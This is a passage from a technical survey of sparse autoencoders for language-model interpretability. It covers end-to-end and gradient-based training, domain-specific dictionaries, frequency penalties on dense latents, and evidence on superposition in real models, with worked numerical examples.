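½P(1 − P)(0.01Δa + 2Δb)²

where P is the probability of the correct token. An error in b counts 40,000 times as much as an equally large error in a. The weighting also adjusts to each input, because P(1 − P) is small wherever the model is already confident.

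In this formula, an error of 2 in a cancels an error of −0.01 in b, so an autoencoder trained on this objective can get the activations badly wrong and still produce the right output. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a version that adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers to the objective.

At similar values of L0 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they found the following:

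| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (standard) | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| Output only | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |

Over a wider range of L0, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as the standard autoencoder did. Giving the standard autoencoder more latents or twice as much data made no noticeable difference.

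The output-only version reconstructed the activations of later layers much less accurately, as one might expect from the formula. It also learned quite different latents from different random seeds, which means many dictionaries can produce the same output. Adding the later-layer errors to the loss largely fixed both problems, and that version's automated interpretability scores were no different from the standard autoencoder's at a similar L0. Training either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the standard autoencoder.

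### Choosing latents by gradient

The g-SAE keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss and changes how TopK chooses latents. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, rank latents by

zᵢ + βzᵢ|dᵢ·∇L|

where dᵢ is the latent's direction and ∇L is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss with respect to the activation vector. The k latents with the highest scores stay on at their ordinary activations zᵢ. Latents outside the top k get no gradient, so training improves mainly those with a large estimated effect on the loss.

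They chose β = 100,000, which has a moderate effect because dᵢ·∇L is so small. Its average size in the layer they studied was about 0.000025, so a typical latent's score is about 3.5 times its activation. A latent with no effect on the loss has a score equal to its activation, so its activation must be about 3.5 times as large to rank equally with a typical latent.

On GPT-2 small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK autoencoders with the same L0, and raised the prediction loss slightly less. The two designs differed more in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activation vector and measured the change in probability of the tokens that the direction most promotes. The average increase was more than five times as large as with TopK, and the effect on other tokens was smaller. The strongest latents of the two designs had similar effects, so most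 of the gain came from g-SAEs having fewer latents with almost no effect.

They also compared TopK and g-SAEs with an end-to-end TopK autoencoder. At an L0 of 32, 43% of latents stayed off for five batches in a row with TopK, compared with 34% for g-SAEs and 29% for end-to-end training. Human raters found TopK and g-SAE latents about equally interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so. The median g-SAE latent was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end training, but g-SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens.

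A serious objection to using the prediction loss for this choice is that the loss depends on which token comes next. Two texts with the same beginning produce the same activation vector, but a g-SAE can represent it with different latents depending on how each text continues. The latents then contain information that the language model didn't have, which could also make the prediction loss look better than it should. The same dependence makes g-SAEs awkward to use while a model is generating text, since the next token isn't known yet. Olmo and colleagues mention a different drawback, that every use of the autoencoder requires a partial forward and backward pass through the language model.

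Olmo and colleagues also warn that a model's output may barely change close to an activation vector but change sharply further away, in which case the gradient would underestimate a latent's importance.

### From full training to a short fine-tune

Later work trained on the output only during a short final stage. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) first trains the autoencoder on reconstruction as usual, then uses a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, or 0.5–10% of a typical training run. He rescales the KL term on each batch to equal the reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative strength when the objective changes.

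This stage removed 20–50% of the rise in prediction loss that the autoencoder caused. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At an L0 of 20, it did worse and hadn't finished converging. The savings can be much larger when researchers train several autoencoders on one layer, because ordinary training can stop the language model at that layer and reuse its activations for every autoencoder. Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training can need up to 48 times as much computation to produce the activations.

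*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reverses the approach by keeping the autoencoder fixed and training small changes to the language model around it. The improvement is similar, but the researcher is then explaining a model slightly different from the original.

Karvonen found that combining these methods helped little more than using one alone. Even a rank-2 adapter, which corrects the autoencoder's weights along only two directions, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. He concludes that autoencoders trained on reconstruction share an error that is easy to correct. If so, most of the improvement in prediction loss doesn't come from giving latents to thousands of important features that the autoencoder had missed. A short fine-tuning stage at a low learning rate seems unlikely to reorganise a dictionary that much.

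Fine-tuning ReLU autoencoders lowered the prediction loss but had mixed effects on SAEBench, a collection of tests for autoencoders. The autoencoders became better for detecting named concepts from a few latents and for editing one fact without changing related ones, but worse for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Making rare features common

A researcher interested in a particular subject can train on text where that subject's features are more common. This raises each feature's density and so its chance of getting a latent, but it doesn't reduce shrinkage the way a lower penalty would.

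With λ = 0.4, a latent for the imaginary Django feature reduces the average loss by about 96 times the feature's density, while a latent for the second-half feature reduces it by 7.2. The Django feature would have to be active on 7.5% of tokens, instead of 0.01%, to get a latent ahead of the second-half feature. Even using a collection of Django manuals might not be enough, because the second-half feature is just as common in manuals as in other text. Changing the text helps most when the competing features belong to other subjects.

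In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these with Gemma Scope's autoencoders for general text. The medical autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variance at every L0 and kept the language model's predictions closer to the original.

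The medical autoencoders' latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents that the paper lists for comparison respond mostly to general language, such as the word "often" or the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues also tried to predict each autoencoder's reconstruction error from the activation vector using a linear map. The predictions were less accurate for the medical autoencoders, which suggests that they missed fewer features that a linear dictionary could represent.

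An autoencoder should do better on the kind of text it was trained on. About 94% of the examples come from one set of medical entrance-exam questions, and all of them have the same format, so some of the advantage may come from learning that format. A comparison with an autoencoder trained by the same procedure on 50 million tokens of general text would separate the effect of the subject from other differences in training, but the study doesn't include one.

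In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) compared fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder on text similar to physics papers with fine-tuning it on general web text. The autoencoder had been trained on general text for the language model Gemma-2b. They used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of text in a general web collection that resembled a 9,200-token sample from physics papers. At the same L0, the autoencoder fine-tuned on this text preserved the language model's predictions on physics text better than the one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Its latents also covered more of the rare words in physics papers.

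The advantage extended to physics text in another format, but training on text found by matching keywords worked much less well there. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on physics papers but worsened them elsewhere, a sign of overfitting to the papers' style.

Muhamed and colleagues also change the loss, so that examples the autoencoder reconstructs badly count for more. If Lⱼ is the loss on example j, their tilted loss is

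(1/t) ln(average of exp(tLⱼ))

An example's influence on training is proportional to exp(tLⱼ), where Lⱼ is its loss. With t = 1, an example with a loss of 3 has 7.4 times the influence of one with a loss of 1. As t grows, training concentrates on the example with the highest loss in each batch. This reportedly detects rare concepts better but gives less precise control over individual concepts.

The tilted loss treats a hard example the same way whether it is hard because it contains a rare concept or because the text is garbled. A large error also doesn't mean that the missing feature affects the model's output.

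In a practical test, researchers used specialised autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their gender. Accuracy for the group it classified worst rose by 12.5%. This is better evidence of usefulness than reconstruction quality is, but it comes from a single classifier built on Pythia-70M.

A latent trained on selected text may also be unreliable on ordinary text. Suppose selection raises a feature's density from 0.001 to 0.1, and training sets its latent's threshold to the best value for the higher density. In the earlier example with a feature five times the size of the noise, about 63% of that latent's activations on ordinary text would be false. Researchers should reset the threshold on the text where they will use the autoencoder.

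### Comparisons between the methods

None of these studies tests all the approaches on one model. Olmo and colleagues compare g-SAEs with end-to-end training, and Karvonen compares full end-to-end training with fine-tuning and with adapting the language model. Chaudhry and colleagues test their method against versions with only the adaptive weights or only the squared penalty. On Pythia-70M, the weights-only version often collapsed and the penalty-only version had more than 200 latents active per token, so neither comparison isolates the weights' effect.

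The published results can't be compared directly because each study uses a different measure of success. Reweighting the error raised interpretability scores, the adaptive penalty reduced the number of dead latents, and end-to-end training lowered the prediction loss. A method can improve one measure and worsen another. The adaptive penalty also reduced the share of variance explained, and Karvonen's fine-tuning lowered the prediction loss but had mixed results on other measures.

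## Should latents that fire very often be penalised more?

Google DeepMind has trained autoencoders with a penalty that depends only on how often each latent fires and is larger for dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders learn more dense latents than gated autoencoders do, and people often can't find a meaning for these latents when they read the text that activates them.

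Dense latents are few, but they can make up a large share of the latents active on a token. In JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,072 latents, less than 0.06% are dense, which is at most 78. If 78 latents fire on 20% of tokens on average, they would supply 15.6 of the latents active on an average token, or about a quarter when the average L0 is 60.

### Why L0 tolerates dense latents

An L0 penalty depends on the sum of the latents' densities, not on how that sum is distributed among them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), attribute dense latents to this. If a dense latent reduces the reconstruction error enough, other latents can fire less often to compensate. TopK doesn't constrain the distribution either, because k fixes only the total.

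L1 has no term for frequency either, but it penalises each activation in proportion to its size. In the earlier example of features competing for latents, the weak, common feature's latent lowered the loss by only a fifth as much under L1 as under L0, while the strong, common feature's latent lowered it by two thirds as much. L1 should therefore discourage latents that fire on many tokens more if they fire weakly than if they fire strongly.

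There is little evidence for this difference. In a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the JumpReLU developers guessed that an L1 penalty would remove the dense latents, but the team hadn't checked. In *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, Farrell (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an approximation to L0. The penalty on an activation a was a/(a + 0.2), which levels off near 1 for large activations. One of these autoencoders had seven latents, each active on more than 20% of tokens, that were missing from the L1 autoencoder used for comparison.

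However, the two autoencoders also differed in other parts of their training. Farrell tried the tanh function, another penalty that levels off for large activations, and it produced no dense latents. Levelling off is therefore not enough to explain dense latents.

### Farrell's penalty on rare latents

Farrell also added a penalty based on frequency, but it charges latents for firing too rarely. For a latent of density p, it is proportional to

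ReLU(log₁₀ 0.00001 − log₁₀ p)

The penalty term is zero for a latent active on more than one token in 100,000 and one unit for a latent active on one token in a million. It was meant to prevent dead latents. One autoencoder with this term had 94 dead latents out of 24,576, compared with 3,777 for the L1 autoencoder. The one with this term also had a slightly lower L0 and about 30% less squared error.

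Both changes to the loss seem to have contributed. In the comments on the post, Farrell reported that half or more of the latents could die without the frequency term. With the frequency term and an ordinary L1 penalty, the error was similar but L0 was about twice as high.

Farrell also tried the reverse of this term, which penalises latents above a maximum density. It worked to some extent but was no more effective than the other version, so Farrell left it out. The version Farrell kept, which penalises latents below a minimum density, is risky for rare features. If a feature really occurs once in a million tokens, its latent can avoid the penalty only by also firing on something else.

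### How an average hides dense latents

Researchers often average automated interpretability scores over an autoencoder's latents, so each latent counts equally, however often a reader would meet it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder that uses one latent per dimension to reconstruct the whole activation vector, and all its other latents to detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens. With GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and 46,080 latents, 98% of the latents would be easy to describe. If these score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.98. But a typical token might activate all 768 latents that score 0 and only one that scores 1.

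Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also weight each latent's score by its density. The weighted average measures how readable the active latents are on a randomly chosen token. In this example, it is 1/769, or about 0.001.

### DeepMind's frequency penalty

The DeepMind penalty adds a second term to L0. If pᵢ is latent i's density, estimated from the current batch, the penalty is

λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

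The first part is the usual L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the density, and p₀ is the density at which the two parts are equal. As a latent's density pᵢ increases, its total penalty grows at a rate of λ(1 + 2pᵢ/p₀). With p₀ = 0.1, this rate is 1.02λ for a latent of density 0.001 and 11λ for one of density 0.5, so the penalty is almost the same as L0 for most latents.

A simpler penalty would use only the squared density of each latent. For a fixed average density, minimising this penalty minimises the variance of the densities, which pushes latents towards similar densities. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rejected it because this leaves too few latents that fire rarely, as well as too few that fire often.

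They tested their penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with 131,000 latents. It largely eliminated the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency histogram. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU autoencoder but still compared well with TopK and gated autoencoders.

Unweighted average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. When the team weighted the scores by density, the new penalty tended to beat the standard JumpReLU penalty, but gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the new penalty's weighted scores rose while those of TopK and gated autoencoders fell, and the team had no good explanation for this. They didn't test steering or probing.

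In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind trained all of them with a frequency penalty and a version of the Matryoshka loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the main penalty now keeps L0 near a target and a secondary penalty acts on dense latents. An aggressive setting removed every latent with a density above 10%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, more frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rare ones, so the case for removing them is weaker than the earlier examples suggest.

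### Do dense latents come from the model?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are a product of training or reflect something in the activations. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained.

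The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents still appeared when the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents was removed instead. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off early.

So whether TopK training produces dense latents depends on the data. But the experiment doesn't prove that the model has dense features. Suppose 40 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, all have a component along one direction. On about 33% of tokens, at least one of these features is active, so a latent along that direction could be dense, and removing the direction would remove the latent. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

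*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that most dense latents are paired with another latent that points in the opposite direction and never fires on the same token. They found these pairs in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B.

A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent a quantity that can lie on either side of its offset. If the quantity is above the offset half the time, each latent can fire on up to half of all tokens. Such a pair may instead represent two separate features that never occur together.

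*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, listed in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers* in June 2026, proposes using one latent that can take either sign. This would change the frequency penalty. With p₀ = 0.1, the total penalty is 4λ for two opposed latents that are each active on 40% of tokens, but 7.2λ for one signed latent active on 80% of tokens, even though the signed latent carries the same information and has the same L0.

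The workshop paper also found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This can happen, for example, when two quantities are nonzero on every token. An autoencoder with one signed latent for each quantity uses two latents per token. If it rotates both directions by 45 degrees, it still uses two latents per token and reconstructs the activations perfectly, so L0 does not favour the correct directions.

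An L1 penalty doesn't always favour the correct directions. If two quantities are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average total activation is 1 with the correct directions and 0.94 with directions rotated by 45 degrees, so L1 favours the wrong ones. A dense subspace can therefore be meaningful even when each latent in it is hard to interpret.

### What dense latents do

Farrell looked at nine latents with densities above 10% in GPT-2 small. Three responded to a token's position in the text. Others fired near the start of a sentence, after articles, after commas or on nouns. One fired on everything except the first token, and one had no clear meaning. Farrell thought several probably mixed meanings.

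Sun and colleagues made a more systematic search through the layers of Gemma-2-2B, using JumpReLU autoencoders from the original Gemma Scope collection.

| What the latents track | Where they are common | How the team identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position throughout | Correlation with the distance from the last full stop, line break or start of the text |
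| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers | Word class predicts firing fairly well |
| The current topic within a text | Middle layers | Steering moves the continuation towards that topic |
| How certain the next prediction is | Near the end | Removing the direction changes the spread of the probabilities |
| The first letter of the next token | The last layer | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens start with the same letter |

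They also found a pair of opposed latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction that carries massive activations in many models. Together, these groups account for less than half of the dense latents.

The topic latents show how a standard interpretability score can miss a latent's function. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and prompted another language model to judge which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs they list, the second model couldn't decide in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

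They suggest that these directions track whichever topic is active, although they can't rule out an abstract property that is hard to describe. A score based on examples from many texts would be low in either case, so a low score doesn't show that the latent is useless.

The latents linked to certainty mostly lie in directions that the model's output matrix maps to nearly zero. They can still affect the output because the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length before applying that matrix. Suppose the part of the vector that the matrix uses has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling makes the useful part 3/5 of the standard length. Without the rest, the useful part would have the full standard length, and the model's prediction would be more confident.

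Sun and colleagues found this effect when they removed one opposed pair. The model's predictions became more certain, and the change was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Some other latents in the same group had almost no effect on certainty, so we can't tell what a latent does just from its being in the group.

### The risk of splitting a dense feature

Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that their penalty might split an unreadable dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as unreadable. The first-letter latents show how strong the incentive to split can be. In layer 25, one latent for tokens starting with T has a density of 16%, while latents for longer beginnings, such as "br" and "sl", have densities of about 0.6%.

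With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty on the T latent is 0.16 × (1 + 1.6)λ, or about 0.42λ. If 26 latents for longer beginnings divided the same tokens among them, each with a density of about 0.6%, their total penalty would be only 0.17λ, even though L0 and the reconstruction could be the same. Each new latent might be easy to describe, but if the model uses a single direction for T, the dictionary would no longer have a single latent for that direction.

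A reader raised the general form of this objection in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The reader suggested that dense latents might span a real dense subspace or represent a multidimensional feature, in which case splitting them could move the dictionary further from the model's features while improving interpretability scores. The reader also objected that the penalty is ad hoc, whereas ordinary sparsity relates to how briefly one can describe the activations.

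In one reply, the team accepted that something like this was plausible and said they would have checked further if they had still been working on sparse autoencoders. In another, they defended ad hoc training methods, which have often worked well in machine learning when researchers evaluate them by what they care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what researchers care about.

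The later results on topic latents support the reader's doubt, because those latents can steer the text even when no single description fits them. Sun and colleagues also criticise ad hoc penalties on dense latents and suggest setting aside part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces. It is still unclear how many dense latents should be kept, since more than half remain unexplained.

### Reading latents and detecting features

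The Bayesian threshold from earlier changes with density in the opposite direction to the frequency penalty. The table shows how much each rule penalises an activation, with p₀ = 0.1 for the frequency penalty. The units differ, so only the trend within each column matters.

| Density | Bayesian price, in units of σ² | Frequency penalty, in units of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
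| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11 |

The Bayesian rule is for deciding whether a known feature is present on a token, and it requires less evidence when the feature is common. The frequency penalty instead influences which latents the autoencoder learns during training, and it favours a dictionary of latents that a person can interpret.

The frequency penalty makes a real dense feature harder to detect. Suppose a feature is present on 30% of tokens, its size is five times the noise, and λ is set to the best value for a feature of density 0.001. With the Bayesian penalty for the feature's own density, its latent would miss 1% of the feature's occurrences. With an ordinary L0 penalty, it would miss 13%. With the frequency penalty, it would miss 77%, because the penalty falls as the latent fires less often, and the threshold settles at that point.

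That latent would be active on only 6.8% of tokens, so it would no longer count as dense, even though the feature is as common as before. A researcher using it as a detector could lower its threshold after training. This would recover the missed occurrences if the latent still has the right direction, but it wouldn't recombine a feature that had been split across several latents.

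## Do features in language models share dimensions as toy models predict?

How many dense latents an autoencoder should keep depends on what the language model represents, and most predictions about what it represents come from toy networks. Researchers can check four of these predictions in a language model.

| Prediction | What researchers have measured in language models |
|---|---|
| The network represents more features than it has dimensions | Overlaps between the vectors for output tokens, and counts of autoencoder latents |
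| Rarer features share dimensions more | How sparse the activations are, but not how sharing varies with rarity |
| Important features suffer less interference | Mainly the behaviour of single neurons and directions |
| Loss falls with width at a set rate | The loss of open models of different widths |

### Loss and width

Liu, Liu and Gore, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the toy network on features that differ only in frequency. In many of their runs, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer features. They also used weight decay to control how much features share dimensions. Ordinary weight decay can leave the network with roughly one feature per dimension, while a reversed version, which pulls every feature's vector towards length one, gives every feature a direction.

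If the network gives its m dimensions to the m most common features and drops the rest, the loss is proportional to the total density of the dropped features. When feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, this total falls as 1/m^(α−1), so the rate depends on the data. If every feature has a direction, the loss comes from overlaps between directions. Many unit vectors spread evenly through m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. With 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01, whether feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly.

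Steep power laws are an exception. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly perpendicular, so the rarest features overlap more. The total density of the features beyond rank m²/2 falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues observed, but did not derive, that the loss exponent in the trained networks was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α−1). At α = 2, doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter instead of a half. The common features also had longer vectors and smaller overlaps than the rare ones, which agrees with the third prediction if frequency counts as importance.

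A language model has no list of features, so the team treated each token in the vocabulary as one. The model's last matrix, the language model head, has a row for each token, and the token's score is the product of that row with the final activation vector. The team examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's row had a nonzero length, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts that the loss falls as 1/m. The team fitted the models' losses with a separate constant for each family and dataset, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

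If the model represented only as many tokens as it has dimensions, its loss would fall much more slowly with width than the fitted exponent implies. For example, with 50,000 tokens and α = 1, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would reduce the part of the loss that depends on width by 17%. The reduction is 50% under the 1/m law and 47% under the fitted exponent.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than the loss. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement shows that the rows are spread out, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference. An average over all pairs of tokens can't show whether common tokens overlap less than rare ones. The first prediction holds for tokens almost automatically, because the designers chose a vocabulary much larger than the width. The analysis also does not measure the middle layers, as Shi and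 colleagues point out, and a feature such as "this text is in French" belongs there.

The loss has other possible explanations. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite a toy model that predicts a 1/width law without superposition, because the errors of many noisy parameters doing the same job average out. However, they think this model applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

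### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition inside a network using a sparse autoencoder. They take each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and compute

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

They call F the number of effective features. Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of dimensions gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

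To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks, each with 20 features in five dimensions, and an autoencoder on each network. The measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed from the toy network's weights. In Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active in an early layer with 512 dimensions. The paper gives 5,600 effective features for this layer in one place and about 10,000 in another, which is about 11 or 20 features per dimension.

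These figures depend on the autoencoder's settings. In a small network trained on a logic task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty was at least 0.1. At a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the autoencoder splitting features. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

F can also miss superposition among rare features, where toy models predict the most sharing. Bereska and colleagues note that a network with 1,000 features might have an F of only 50 if most of them are rarely active. With 100 dimensions, that network would score 0.5, which counts as no superposition, even though 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions have to overlap.

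One experiment by Bereska and colleagues supports the link between sparsity and features sharing dimensions. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. Reversal needed about 12 effective features and sorting about 10. When the networks had fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and the features did not start to share dimensions. The researchers think this is because the features in such tasks are active on most inputs, but they didn't vary the sparsity to check.

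### How sparse are the activations?

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) estimates how many features are active at once. It uses sparse coding, which has the same L1 loss as a standard autoencoder but finds the activations for each input by repeated optimisation rather than in one encoder step. The final loss is then divided by λ times the largest activation. If the reconstruction is perfect, this gives the sum of the activations divided by the largest one. For example, three equal activations score 3, and activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 score 2.

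On artificial data, the score matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then flattened. The token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of GPT-2 and other small models scored within this reliable range and well below random normally distributed vectors. In four small BERT models, an older type of language model, the embeddings were the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again.

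This supports the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, at least in small models. But Deng and colleagues warn that the method may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the activations then look like random noise. Strong superposition could therefore be mistaken for a lack of sparse features. The projection test and sparse probing also suggested that about 200 features are active on a token in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. If so, that is ten times the method's range.

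A model may need more width to read its features when more of them are active at once. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) studies features with random directions, which the model reads by projecting onto each one. For a typical set of k active features out of n, the required width grows as k log n, so increasing the number of active features requires far more width than adding rare features to the total. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination of active features requires a width that grows roughly as k².

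By a rough calculation, even typical interference would cause many false activations. If k features of size 1 are active in d dimensions, the interference in the readout of any other feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With k = 200 and Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, this is 0.29. A threshold of 0.5 would produce a false activation in about 4.5% of readouts. If the model had 100,000 features, around 4,500 would falsely appear active, compared with the 200 that really are.

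A more even arrangement of directions would hardly help, because random directions already have close to the lowest possible average squared overlap. The model might have fewer features, or use well-separated directions for features that occur together. It might also read features in several nonlinear steps. Vompa argues that transformers can do this and could therefore hold more features than a standard autoencoder can read in one step. It is unknown whether trained models do this.

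### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are mixtures of experts. A small component called the router sends each input to a few subnetworks (the experts), and the others stay idle. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. If a rarely needed neuron runs only when needed, it uses little compute, so there is less to gain from sharing it among features.

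Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured how many features toy networks represent per dimension. Each network had 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. One network was ordinary, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose.

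The two-feature rule suggests why. Denser features gain less from sharing dimensions, and a router makes features denser among the inputs an expert receives. In networks with ten experts, an expert with one dedicated feature received about 10% of all inputs, but 18% or 24% of the inputs containing that feature, depending on how training started. The feature was therefore 1.9 to 2.4 times as dense among that expert's inputs as overall.

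The ordinary network had the lowest loss at every sparsity level, so less sharing did not make the networks better, although the gap narrowed as experts were added. The comparison favours the ordinary network because it used all 20 dimensions on each input, while the others used only four or five.

The abrupt transitions of the two-feature phase diagram also became gradual with several experts. Importance still mattered, but relative to the other features an expert handled. When Chaudhari and colleagues assigned features to experts at random at the start of training, each expert gave dedicated dimensions only to its most important features. They list a sparsity of 0.1 for this run, so each feature is active on 90% of inputs. Ordinary toy networks also give important features their own dimensions when features are active that often.

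They describe the transfer to real mixture-of-experts models as uncertain. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the 2022 prediction in their survey.

### Storing features and computing with them

The toy network only has to store features and restore them. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more room. In theory, the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. Shi and colleagues describe a much lower limit for a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of "feature A and feature B" combinations. With fixed depth and precision, the list can have only about m²/log m entries, though a network specialised for one list might compute more.

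Training may not find a shared solution even when one exists. In a 2025 experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the functions shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up mixed the inputs together slightly, and the network lost this advantage when they removed the mixing.

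Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network computed half the functions and dropped the others. When the loss used fourth powers of the errors instead, the network shared neurons among functions, with each function using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 functions. Higher powers penalise a few large errors more heavily relative to many moderate ones. If dropping half the functions leaves an error of 1 on each dropped function, sharing gives a lower squared-error loss only if the error on every function is below 0.71, but with fourth powers an error below 0.84 is enough.

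Squared error leads to sharing in the storage task but not in this computing task. A language model's training loss is neither squared error nor fourth-power error, so we can't infer from either experiment how much its computations share neurons.

### Correlated and multi-dimensional features

Most features in toy models are independent, whereas features of text often depend on each other. For example, "starts with S" is active whenever the feature for the word "short" is, so the two can't usefully form an opposite pair, however rare "short" is. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to predict which features share a dimension.

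Some features may also need more than one direction. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent days of the week, months and years as points on circles, each in a two-dimensional subspace. Replacing the activations in these subspaces with those from another input changed the models' answers on two sets of templated questions, so the models use the subspaces for these questions. But this result doesn't show whether each circle is one feature or several.

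Seven separate day features could form the same circle. Suppose at most one day is active at a time, always with size 1. Neighbouring directions on the circle are 51 degrees apart, so an active day raises its neighbours' readouts to 0.62 of its own. If each vector has a squared length of 2.65 and the offset is −1.65, the active day's readout is 2.65 − 1.65 = 1 and its neighbours' readouts are zero. The remaining readouts are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero, and two dimensions are enough to recover all seven features exactly.

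On this reading, the circle is strong superposition, with 3.5 features per dimension, while on the other it is a single two-dimensional feature that shares no dimensions. An autoencoder might have seven latents in either case, so counting latents can't distinguish the two readings. The model's computation would be better evidence, for example whether it adds two days by rotating the circle or by looking up each pair of days separately.

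### Structure in the data or in the model

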